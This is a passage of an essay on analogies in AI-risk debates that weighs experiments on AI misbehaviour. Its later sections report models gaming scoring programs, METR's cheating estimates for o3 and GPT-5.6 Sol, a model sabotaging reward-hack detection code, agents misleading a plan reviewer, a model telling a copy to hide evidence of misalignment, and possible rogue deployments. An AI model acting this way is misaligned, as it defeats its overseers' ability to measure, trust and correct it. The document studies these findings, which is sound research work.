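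Another reader expected even honest people to let bad arguments for their own conclusions pass, because they have limited time and spend it on bad arguments for conclusions they think are false. The same reader added that needless fear of AI would mainly delay its benefits, while misplaced confidence could kill everyone. That difference is a reason to act cautiously, but it doesn't make a comparison more accurate. A community that mostly criticises one side's arguments will probably become more confident than its evidence justifies.

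Optimists can also be lenient about their own analogies. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two researchers who think AI will be fairly easy to control, have compared aligning an AI to teaching a person, with the difference that developers can inspect and change everything inside the network. One of Barnett's critics complained that Pope and Belrose do little to check whether humans are born with dispositions that make them easier to teach.

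Some people criticise analogies whose conclusions they accept. One argument for pessimism compares a trained AI to a shape that has to match a drawing only at the points where somebody checks it. Countless shapes would pass, so nobody knows which one training will produce. A critic who thinks AI will quite probably kill everyone called this misleading, because training does not pick at random among the networks that fit the data. Evidence suggests that it favours simple ones, so the question is whether the simplest network that fits is one that people would want. A defender replied that this makes little difference to the danger, because developers don't know which data would make the simplest fit the right one. That may be so, but someone relying on the analogy would miss that simplicity matters, and simplicity is something researchers can investigate.

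### Starting an argument rather than ending it

Several of Barnett's critics defended analogies as a way to find disagreements quickly, because an analogy conveys many assumptions in a few words. If one person compares AI to a chimpanzee and another compares it to a retriever, they may discover within minutes that they disagree about how deeply training shapes a system, whereas explaining their whole views of AI would take hours.

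Readers suggested two ways to make this work better. A speaker could give a rival analogy alongside the preferred one and explain where AI lies between them. A listener could answer one comparison with another, as long as both people then examined the differences. Otherwise they would be playing what forum users call "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps citing past cases that favour its view. The reader who warned of this thought that analogies differ from reference classes only by degree, and that a reference class is good to the extent that nobody disputes it.

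Presenting two competing analogies is fair only if the other side would accept the second one. Wiblin and Cotra discussed Google Maps as an alternative to the chimpanzee analogy, but Barnett says few well-informed optimists would choose it.

Another of Barnett's critics thought he was wrong to rank sources as good or bad at all. People have compared language models with mattresses, and physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings. It would be silly to reject the first comparison because nobody can sleep on a language model. On this view, a listener should find out what point the speaker is making and whether the source supports it. Robin Hanson similarly remarked that no feature is deep or shallow in itself.

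A researcher who mostly agreed with Barnett said he uses analogies as shorthand and could restate all of them in something like computer code. Whether an analogy can be restated this way is a demanding but good test. The thermostat analogy passes when the subject is the training procedure, but the chimpanzee analogy doesn't, because nobody can yet say what in a network would correspond to a chimpanzee's temper.

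### The comparison with human evolution

Barnett's other example of a selective choice is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as they can. People enjoy sex and sweet food, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but they now use contraception and eat ice cream. Nate Soares made this the central analogy for his forecast that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its alignment will turn out to be shallow and will not extend with them.

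Soares worries that a single system trained in one setting will behave differently in another. Pope objects that evolution is not an example of this. People learn throughout their lives, so a child who grows up near an ice cream shop is the product of a new training run on new data, not a Stone Age hunter who was trained and then moved to a modern city. Differences between people from separate runs don't show that a single trained system will change when its surroundings do.

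Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns, while training adjusts every number in a network. They think training is more like learning within a lifetime, which they consider fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

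The best reply, from a reader of their essay, is that although developers can change every number in a model, they choose a scoring method and a standard rule for adjusting the numbers, not the numbers themselves. The method and rule together are simple enough to fit easily into a genome. Genes also specify how a brain develops and learns, so evolution's control may be at least as fine as developers' control is in practice.

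This reply leaves out the training data, which developers can choose and evolution could not. Developers can also change the data and retrain if they dislike the result. But the comparison with a child has a weakness too, because a child who learns to condemn moneylending was born able to feel shame and eager to copy other people, and developers can't assume that a network starts with anything similar. Evolution still shows that a process which selects for one result can produce creatures that pursue another. However, evolution has no intentions, so this counts as misalignment only if we treat evolution as a designer that does.

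### What experiments show about likeness and metaphor

Barnett's complaint that people choose analogies for the image they evoke is partly a claim about psychology. Dedre Gentner, who proposed the structure-mapping theory, tested a similar claim with Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus in experiments published in 1993. They examined whether stories that remind people of each other are also the ones people think make good comparisons.

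The participants read a set of short stories. About a week later they read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one of the originals, a hawk sees that a hunter's arrows miss because they have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks. One new story shared only its plot with this one. A hostile neighbour attacks a small country, but the missiles are badly aimed and miss. The small country offers to sell the neighbour some of its computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. Another new story also had a bird, a man with a bow and a gift of feathers, but a different plot, in which the man breaks his promise and kills the bird.

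In one of the experiments, participants recalled the original story a little more than half the time when a new story had similar characters but a different plot, and about one time in eight when it shared only the plot. They then judged how well someone could draw conclusions from one story to the other, and rated the pairs with the same plot higher. They could recognise a sound comparison when they saw both stories, but the comparisons that came to mind unprompted were mostly superficial.

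If the same is true of AI, a machine that talks will remind people of humans and film robots more readily than of an emissions test. This supports Barnett's advice to search for cases deliberately instead of using whichever comes to mind. It also supports his critics' suggestion of stating rival analogies together, because people who see both may judge them better. But the participants had no stake in whether a hawk resembles a small country, and people who already have strong views about AI may judge analogies less well.

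Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the 2011 experiments that compared crime with a beast and a virus. Participants read a short report about crime in an invented city, Addison. The reports gave the same statistics and differed only in the metaphor. In the first experiment, about three quarters of the people who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with a little over half of those who read the virus version. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the statistics and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

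Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues reported four follow-up experiments that included a version of the report with no metaphor, and they found no effect of the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and they found an effect again in new experiments that accounted for the shift. A metaphor can probably sway some people without their noticing, but the effect seems to depend on the subject, the wording and what people already think. People might be easier to sway about AI if they know less about it than about crime, but experiments about crime can't show whether they are.

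### How metaphors settle into policy

A misleading analogy can do more lasting harm once institutions rely on it. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas traces the influence of metaphors through five stages: what inventors build, what academics study, which problems reach regulators, how officials frame those problems, and how courts rule. He calls a metaphor foundational when it is so embedded in policy that people may no longer recognise it as a metaphor.

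One of Maas's examples is cyberspace. For more than a decade, the US military treated the internet as a "space", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. Maas reports that this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. This account is plausible, but the military might have taken on this role whatever people called the internet.

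Metaphors can influence research in a similar way. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists there came to regard computers as tools to think with rather than machines that might think. Maas says this shifted their research from imitating human thought to managing large systems. In the 1980s, by contrast, an American defence programme spent $1 billion trying to build "machines that think".

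Courts have practical reasons to keep an old comparison. Judges in many countries reason from earlier cases, and stretching an existing law is often easier than passing a new one. In the mid-2000s, American courts considering censorship by search engines compared them with newspaper editorials. More recently, people suing the makers of image generators have called these programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Defenders say the programs store no such copies, and prefer to compare them with an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work of art. The choice of comparison affects whether a court finds that the makers infringed copyright, but whether the programs store copies is a question of fact that somebody who understands the software can answer.

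Two competing analogies can both mislead. In debates about whether to publish AI systems that criminals could misuse, some people appeal to open science, where researchers share their findings. Others appeal to computer security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders because they can repair it. Maas warns that neither analogy may fit AI, because an AI may exploit weaknesses in society, which are much harder to repair than software.

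The comparison with a consumer product may be the most important one for alignment. Maas notes that product-safety rules can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. Such rules might work well for a faulty chatbot sold to the public but do nothing about a misaligned system that did harm inside the laboratory that trained it.

A vivid metaphor doesn't guarantee success, though. Campaigners who drew attention to horrific injuries helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but the same approach has been less effective against "killer robots".

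Maas says that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This makes sense for a lawmaker choosing a framework, but it doesn't work for predictions. If someone infers from the history of aircraft that AI's failures will be visible, that prediction could turn out to be false.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The criticism of the evolution analogy was part of a wider attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published the attack in November 2025 on the website of Mechanize, an AI company they founded. They begin by saying that critics accuse them of doing work that is likely to destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the book is right.

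Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses stories in place of evidence. Its main chapter on misalignment includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. The critics found practically no research on real AI systems in that chapter. This is a strong objection to treating the stories as evidence, since Yudkowsky and Soares chose the endings, but it doesn't apply to the book's other arguments, which can be stated without the stories.

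The book's online supplement does cite real systems. Its examples include AI models that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in test scenarios, a model that cheated on programming tasks, Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively, and chatbots that drove people to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say such behavior is what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives" that only partly overlap with being helpful.

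Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human behaviours, and that Hitler was a person. They add that most chatbots rarely do such things. This counts against the theory that AI has alien drives, but a system doesn't have to be alien to be misaligned. One reader similarly argued that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. Another answered that this was a different argument from the one in the book. Both seem right, and the first reader's argument is harder to refute.

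#### Could anything count against the theory?

The essay's title also reflects a more general complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and Barnett and colleagues say it is rarely, if ever, caught plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly behaviour shows little about an AI's motives, because developers kept training it until it behaved that way.

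Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and nothing about them rules this out, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This is also an analogy, and an important weakness is that office workers know a great deal about people who bake, including that almost none are poisoners, while the two sides disagree about how often AI systems have hidden aims. The analogy also leaves out training, which adjusts an AI system until it produces the desired behavior.

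Their argument is stronger when they ask for a theory that could fail a test. The incidents in the supplement can raise the probability that alignment is hard only if their absence would have lowered it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing some such incidents by 2025 was 95 per cent if alignment is hard and 80 per cent if it is not. Someone who initially gave a 20 per cent probability to alignment being hard should raise it to only about 23 per cent after seeing them, but would have had to lower it to about 6 per cent if there had been none. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably claim that bad behaviour despite training is more informative than good behaviour produced by training, but they can't claim that the incidents support their theory and also that an uneventful record would not have counted against it.

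The same reasoning applies when people credit them with predicting such failures. One reader of the essay pointed out that researchers had already seen learning programs exploit their scores in the 1990s. In a 1998 simulation, a program learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for heading towards a goal and lost nothing for heading away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. People who expected alignment to be easy could also have known about this example, so the prediction that programs would sometimes exploit their scores did not distinguish the two views.

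#### Arguments without observations

The main reply to Barnett and colleagues is that some arguments about AI are logical rather than empirical. One reader argued that the most dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a strategy for behaving well during training and badly afterwards, a more capable AI could presumably think of it too. The same reader complained that critics ask for demonstrations and then dismiss them as artificial.

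This answer works against anyone who refuses to consider a danger until it has happened, but Barnett and colleagues say they don't insist on waiting. They want a theory of training that also predicts something about current systems. The existence of a deceptive strategy shows that an AI could follow it, but not that training tends to produce AIs that do. That depends on what real networks are like, so even a valid argument can't settle the question without a premise about them, and someone has to check whether that premise is true.

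Barnett and colleagues don't always hold themselves to the same standard. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that slow progress would not help, comparing AI with dragons that would one day "look at each other and nod and then roast" the people who enslaved them, however slowly the dragons had grown up. Barnett and colleagues rightly answer that nobody knows how the speed of a dragon's growth affects safety, because there are no dragons. But they also argue that people could make genetic enhancement safe over many generations, before enhanced humans became powerful enough to defeat everyone else, and those humans don't exist either. Their comparison with Microsoft is better because the company is real. Nobody could easily switch Microsoft off, but it could not easily take over the world, which shows that there is a middle ground between helpless and all-powerful systems, though not how long an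 AI would stay there.

### Where the two sides part

If Barnett and colleagues are right, pessimists and optimists differ partly over what counts as evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to locate such differences by analysing transcripts of 463 Lex Fridman podcast episodes published up to April 2025. The podcast has featured many prominent people on both sides.

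They used three language models for most of the analysis. Two separately broke down each speaker's case into a conclusion and its premises, and the third compared and combined their answers. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed to make sense. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement.

On the risk of human extinction, this produced 26 optimistic arguments and 43 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of those 1,072, the models looked for the earliest point at which the two arguments conflicted. The table compares how often each kind of premise was that point with how often it would have been if the models had picked premises at random.

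| Kind of premise | Starting point of the disagreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Current fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Value judgement | 1% | 15% |

Speakers on both sides thought that extinction would be bad, and almost none of their disagreements began with values. They differed mainly over how advanced AI would work and what would happen. Truong and colleagues found that many of the disputes about causes were ultimately about whether AI is something people design or something that emerges from a process they can't fully foresee. The toaster and the chimpanzee differ in the same way.

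Their scheme has no category for disputes about what counts as evidence, so such a dispute would have to appear under another heading. But the two sides supported their conclusions differently. Nearly half the premises in the optimistic arguments about extinction were current facts, while the pessimistic arguments relied more on causes and forecasts. This fits the complaint in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" that pessimists rely too little on observation. It fits the pessimists' reply equally well, since people who expect the future to be unlike the present can't support that view with present facts alone.

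When the models analysed Yann LeCun's turbojet analogy, they recorded his stated fact that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of gradual improvement. They also recorded a causal premise he had left unstated, that AI safety will follow a similar pattern. His listeners could easily accept the fact about engines without noticing that the argument also depends on the unstated premise. About 96 per cent of the arguments about AI in the study had at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about half of their causal premises unstated.

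The percentages are less precise than they look. The 1,118 pairs reuse the same 69 arguments, so one unusual optimist affects 43 pairs. The speakers were all guests on one podcast, and about 88 per cent were men. All three models gave the same answer at least three quarters of the time, but models can make the same mistake. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers and a colleague, language models attributed disagreements to causes too often. The same tendency may have inflated the largest figure in the table.

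The podcast guests disagreed about analogy more directly when they discussed AI and jobs. About 70 per cent of their disagreements over causes in that debate concerned whether history is a reliable guide. Some speakers expected AI to create new jobs as earlier machines had, while others thought the old pattern would fail because AI could do the new jobs too. Truong and colleagues think research could make progress on this by working out which historical comparisons have the right causes.

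They are less hopeful about resolving the dispute over extinction. They think experiments could answer some of the disputed questions and narrow down others, such as whether safeguards will work. But evidence, in their view, can do little to settle the most basic question, whether the danger comes only from human misuse or is inherent in advanced AI. That may be too pessimistic, because part of that question concerns systems that already exist. Researchers can train a network, give it a chance to pursue something its designers did not intend, and see what it does.

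## Do experiments on AI systems bear out what the analogies suggest?

Researchers can test an analogy on real AI systems by turning it into a prediction. The thermostat and the Outcome Pump suggest that a system will satisfy the measure rather than the wish behind it. For a trained network, this predicts reward hacking, or scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the designers wanted the measure to capture. The Volkswagen case suggests that a system may behave well only where people have tested it. This predicts that a network can appear to have learned the intended goal in training and then pursue something else in a new setting.

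Neither prediction specifies how often this will happen, and programs were already exploiting flaws in how they were scored in the 1990s, so one more confirmed case adds little evidence. Experiments are more informative if they show how often systems go wrong, whether the systems had enough information to avoid the mistake, how hard the fault is to correct, and whether more capable systems do worse.

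### A boat and a coin

An early test of the first prediction happened by accident. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners by trial and error. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress, and the researchers had assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

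But the program had no general knowledge of boats or races and could not have worked out what its designers wanted. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence of how a system would act if it understood their aims.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested the second prediction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, so the scoring correctly rewarded the intended goal. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the character generally ignored it and still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its skills in the new setting but pursued the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and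 "go right" had earned the same points, so the researchers could not have told the two goals apart by score, much as the drone's makers could not tell "shoot soldiers" from "shoot people in hats".

In another of their games, the network earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys gained it nothing. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution. The game is better evidence about AI than evolution is, because its designers intended a particular result and used a training procedure like the ones AI developers use.

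The same experiments give optimists some support. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network pursued the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the network then generalised to coins anywhere in the level. This was an easy repair, but the researchers already knew which coincidence to break. For example, someone who doesn't suspect that hats matter won't think of adding pictures of bareheaded soldiers.

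Unlike the Volkswagen case, CoinRun also involved no deception. The network didn't detect when it was being tested or hide its behaviour, and anyone watching could see it run past the coin.

### Systems that could have known better

Modern language models can usually explain what their designers want. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, looked at whether they act on it. The report deals mainly with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which METR had tested on two sets of programming and AI research tasks. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its attempts on one set and roughly 30 per cent on the other, which included a task where it eventually cheated in every attempt. For example, when METR asked for a program that would do a certain calculation quickly, o3's program found the answer that the scoring software had already worked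 out, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

The two rates are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate of how often o3 cheats. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could read the whole scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder.

METR asked o3 ten times whether one of these plans fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most attempts. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

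The thermostat and boat examples don't show whether a system that understands what its designers want will do it. METR's results show that understanding doesn't guarantee this. A milder reading is also possible, because on some tasks o3 reliably said that its actions fit the user's intention, and models may treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

#### When cheating spoils the measurement

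A year later, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measuring what a model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

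| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software, although it thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

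METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse. But METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR's position is consistent, though it may sound as if no result could count against it. As with the cars that passed the emissions test, a clean record would rule out only open misbehaviour, so it would make both alignment and hidden misalignment more probable.

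Similar behaviour has occurred outside planned experiments. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

METR has also studied the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use at these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without anyone knowing, and may well have had a motive for doing so. METR did not claim that they had done so.

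### Does cheating spread?

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model that learned to cheat at programming tasks also behaved worse on unrelated tests. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. Afterwards the model cooperated with people who had harmful aims, for example, and reasoned about concealing harmful aims of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in about 12 per cent of attempts.

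Anthropic's usual training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but the model often still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. This fits the prediction that a system may behave well only in settings like those where people have corrected it. The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat.

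Nobody could have predicted this from a household product. A thermostat that misjudges a house's temperature because it hangs in a warm hallway does not then sabotage the smoke alarm. A better analogy is a person who cheats once and starts to see himself as a cheat. That analogy also suggests why the remedy worked, but only the experiment could show whether it applied. Because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and described the tricks to the model in advance, their result shows that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but not how often it does.

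EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The research group found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. It suspects that its models, from the Qwen 3 family, tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to another. When it trained models on examples of cheating instead, those from the GPT-OSS family generalised much more readily. The results for o3 are therefore a poor guide to how often other models will cheat, even on similar tasks.

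### What it takes to correct a model

A developer who finds a model cheating could use a second model to monitor it, and penalise the first whenever the monitor catches it. METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which strong pressure from such penalties had that effect. Rob Wiblin's worry about penalising what a model writes on its scratchpad therefore has some experimental support. METR suggests that developers use the monitor to find loopholes and then fix the scoring program so that cheating no longer raises the model's score.

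There is also evidence that developers can correct several kinds of misalignment with fairly few resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to do this. They used teams of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each team one of ten faults to correct, such as deception, reward hacking, or giving in to a user's false belief. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small language model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

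Such a contest invites Goodhart's law, because the agents are optimising test scores. Chen and colleagues therefore used three to five tests for each fault and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 out of 100 gains 10 of the 40 points it was missing, so it scores 0.25. The researchers combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that did nothing for one test scored zero overall, however much it improved the others. For each fault, they also kept back one test that the agents never saw.

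For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the fault in almost every set of open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. When the agents could optimise only one test, the improvement did not generalise. The news feed and the emissions scandal likewise suggested that correcting a system requires a measure it was not optimised to satisfy. The experiment also shows that developers can provide such measures for at least some faults in AI.

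The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 researchers, who had each published on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. People who expect AI to improve in many small steps hope that each system can help align the next, and this result is slight evidence that it can.

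The phrase "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important limit, because all ten faults already had tests. Those tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the software that reviewed its plans. None of the detected cheating produced a result that Chen and colleagues reported, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

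*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what could happen without good tests. Even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, their work might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they had not. This is compatible with the success on the ten faults, where tests can expose errors that might go unnoticed in work that is harder to measure.

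Developers' own risk ratings are of limited use here because they concern a model's capabilities, not its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the family of models that includes Sol, classes the models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below "High" for AI self-improvement. A low rating doesn't mean that a model is aligned. METR thinks the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is low for current models more because their capabilities are limited than because they are aligned. That low risk is reassuring about present danger, but it isn't evidence that alignment is easy.

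### From present models to future ones

Most people who find these experiments worrying are worried about later, more capable systems. Inferring from present models to future ones is also reasoning by analogy, but present models are much more like future ones than a thermostat or a company is. Developers may well train future systems in similar ways. Present models can also share processes with future ones that nobody has identified yet, as laboratory mice do with humans. The obvious difference is capability, and it could be critical.

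The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this inference explicitly in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). He starts with the boat-race program and with ChatGPT as it was in January 2023, when it often stated falsehoods confidently and users could trick it into making racist remarks. He argues that neither system failed merely because it lacked skill. Racing normally is easier than what the boat did, and a less capable program might have raced properly because it would not have found the lagoon. Language models often do better when a user rewords the request, which suggests that they already had the ability.

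From these cases, Dung concludes that misalignment is hard to predict and remedy, is sometimes hard to detect, and can arise under different training methods. He adds that it makes systems less useful and is the default result of machine learning. He expects alignment to become harder overall for AI that rivals or exceeds people in many fields, though he sees some reasons for hope. Companies have less incentive to release a system that misalignment has made less useful, and a more capable system may learn better from human feedback.

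Under Paul Bartha's test, an argument by analogy must state a connection that holds in the source, and there must be no known difference that would break that connection in the target. Not all of Dung's main conclusions meet both conditions.

| Dung's conclusion about advanced AI | Connection in his two cases | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment will be harder to detect | People noticed the failures because they could judge the behaviour | Yes, wherever people can no longer judge it |
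| Systems will be better at reward hacking | The boat program found a gap between score and intention that its designers had missed | Probably, though developers may also get better at closing gaps |
| Some misalignment will be the default | Both systems were misaligned despite their designers' efforts | Unclear, because he chose both cases as examples of failure |
| Systems may resist correction or pretend to be aligned | None, since neither system did this | Not by analogy |

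The conclusions about detection and reward hacking hold up best, because Dung identifies a cause for each that greater capability would strengthen. METR's observations also fit. In 2025 it had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, and in 2026 Sol had the highest cheating rate it had detected with its standard software. This is weak evidence that misalignment worsens with capability, because developers also trained the newer models differently, and Qwen and GPT-OSS differ in how readily they generalise cheating for reasons that may have nothing to do with capability.

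Dung's claim about the default has the same weakness as the advocate's argument from a single product. Two failures, however clear, can't show what usually happens in machine learning. He acknowledges that his cases are not exhaustive and that others might have different features.

Dung's most alarming conclusion is that an advanced system might resist being shut down, or appear aligned until it could take control. He bases this on the theory that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it survives and keeps that goal. The theory may be right, but a boat going round in circles is not evidence for it, and accepting Dung's account of the two cases is no reason to become more confident in this conclusion.

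Later experiments provide a better source for the analogy. MacDiarmid's model sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Dung could now use these cases to argue partly by analogy for a conclusion that he could reach only from theory in 2023. But sabotaging code is much easier than preventing a company from shutting a system down, so the analogy supports his claim about motive better than his claim about ability.

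Even a good experiment on present models applies to future ones only if the result still holds as models become more capable, much as dumb holes could support claims about black holes only if the same assumption about fine details held for both. Chen and colleagues checked this over a small range of capability by trying their methods on larger models. People disagree widely about what happens beyond that range. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* cites an informal 2021 survey in which some AI safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5 per cent and others put it above 95. Most of the experiments on language models came later, but they have not tested systems capable of taking control, and much of the disagreement is about those systems.

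### Apes and AI scheming

Some critics think researchers read too much into experiments on present models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) support this criticism by comparing research on "scheming" (when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and think the risks are serious enough to deserve better evidence.

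The ape research seemed successful at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla, had learned more than 1,000. Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he documented and counted Nim's signs instead of collecting the best ones. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

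Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses exaggerated language. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In an experiment on deliberate underperformance, researchers had instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, so its wrong answers might show only that models follow instructions.

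Another of their examples is relevant to the Volkswagen comparison. Researchers found that models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test or from ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when people are testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that classifying a transcript is different from recognising one's own situation. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

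They also propose a control for experiments in which researchers give a model conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut itself down. Researchers could give the same model conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, its wavering over the shutdown would be poor evidence that it was trying to survive.

This analogy compares two groups of researchers, so the large differences between chatbots and chimpanzees don't matter. The mechanism in the ape research is clear. People who expect a certain result, prompt their subject towards it and report only the best examples are likely to find it whether or not it is there. Summerfield and colleagues look for the same practices in particular papers on scheming and find several, so their argument meets Bartha's requirements well. But like the thermostat analogy, this one is unnecessary once the mechanism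 is known, because an experiment without a control is weak evidence whatever happened in the ape research.

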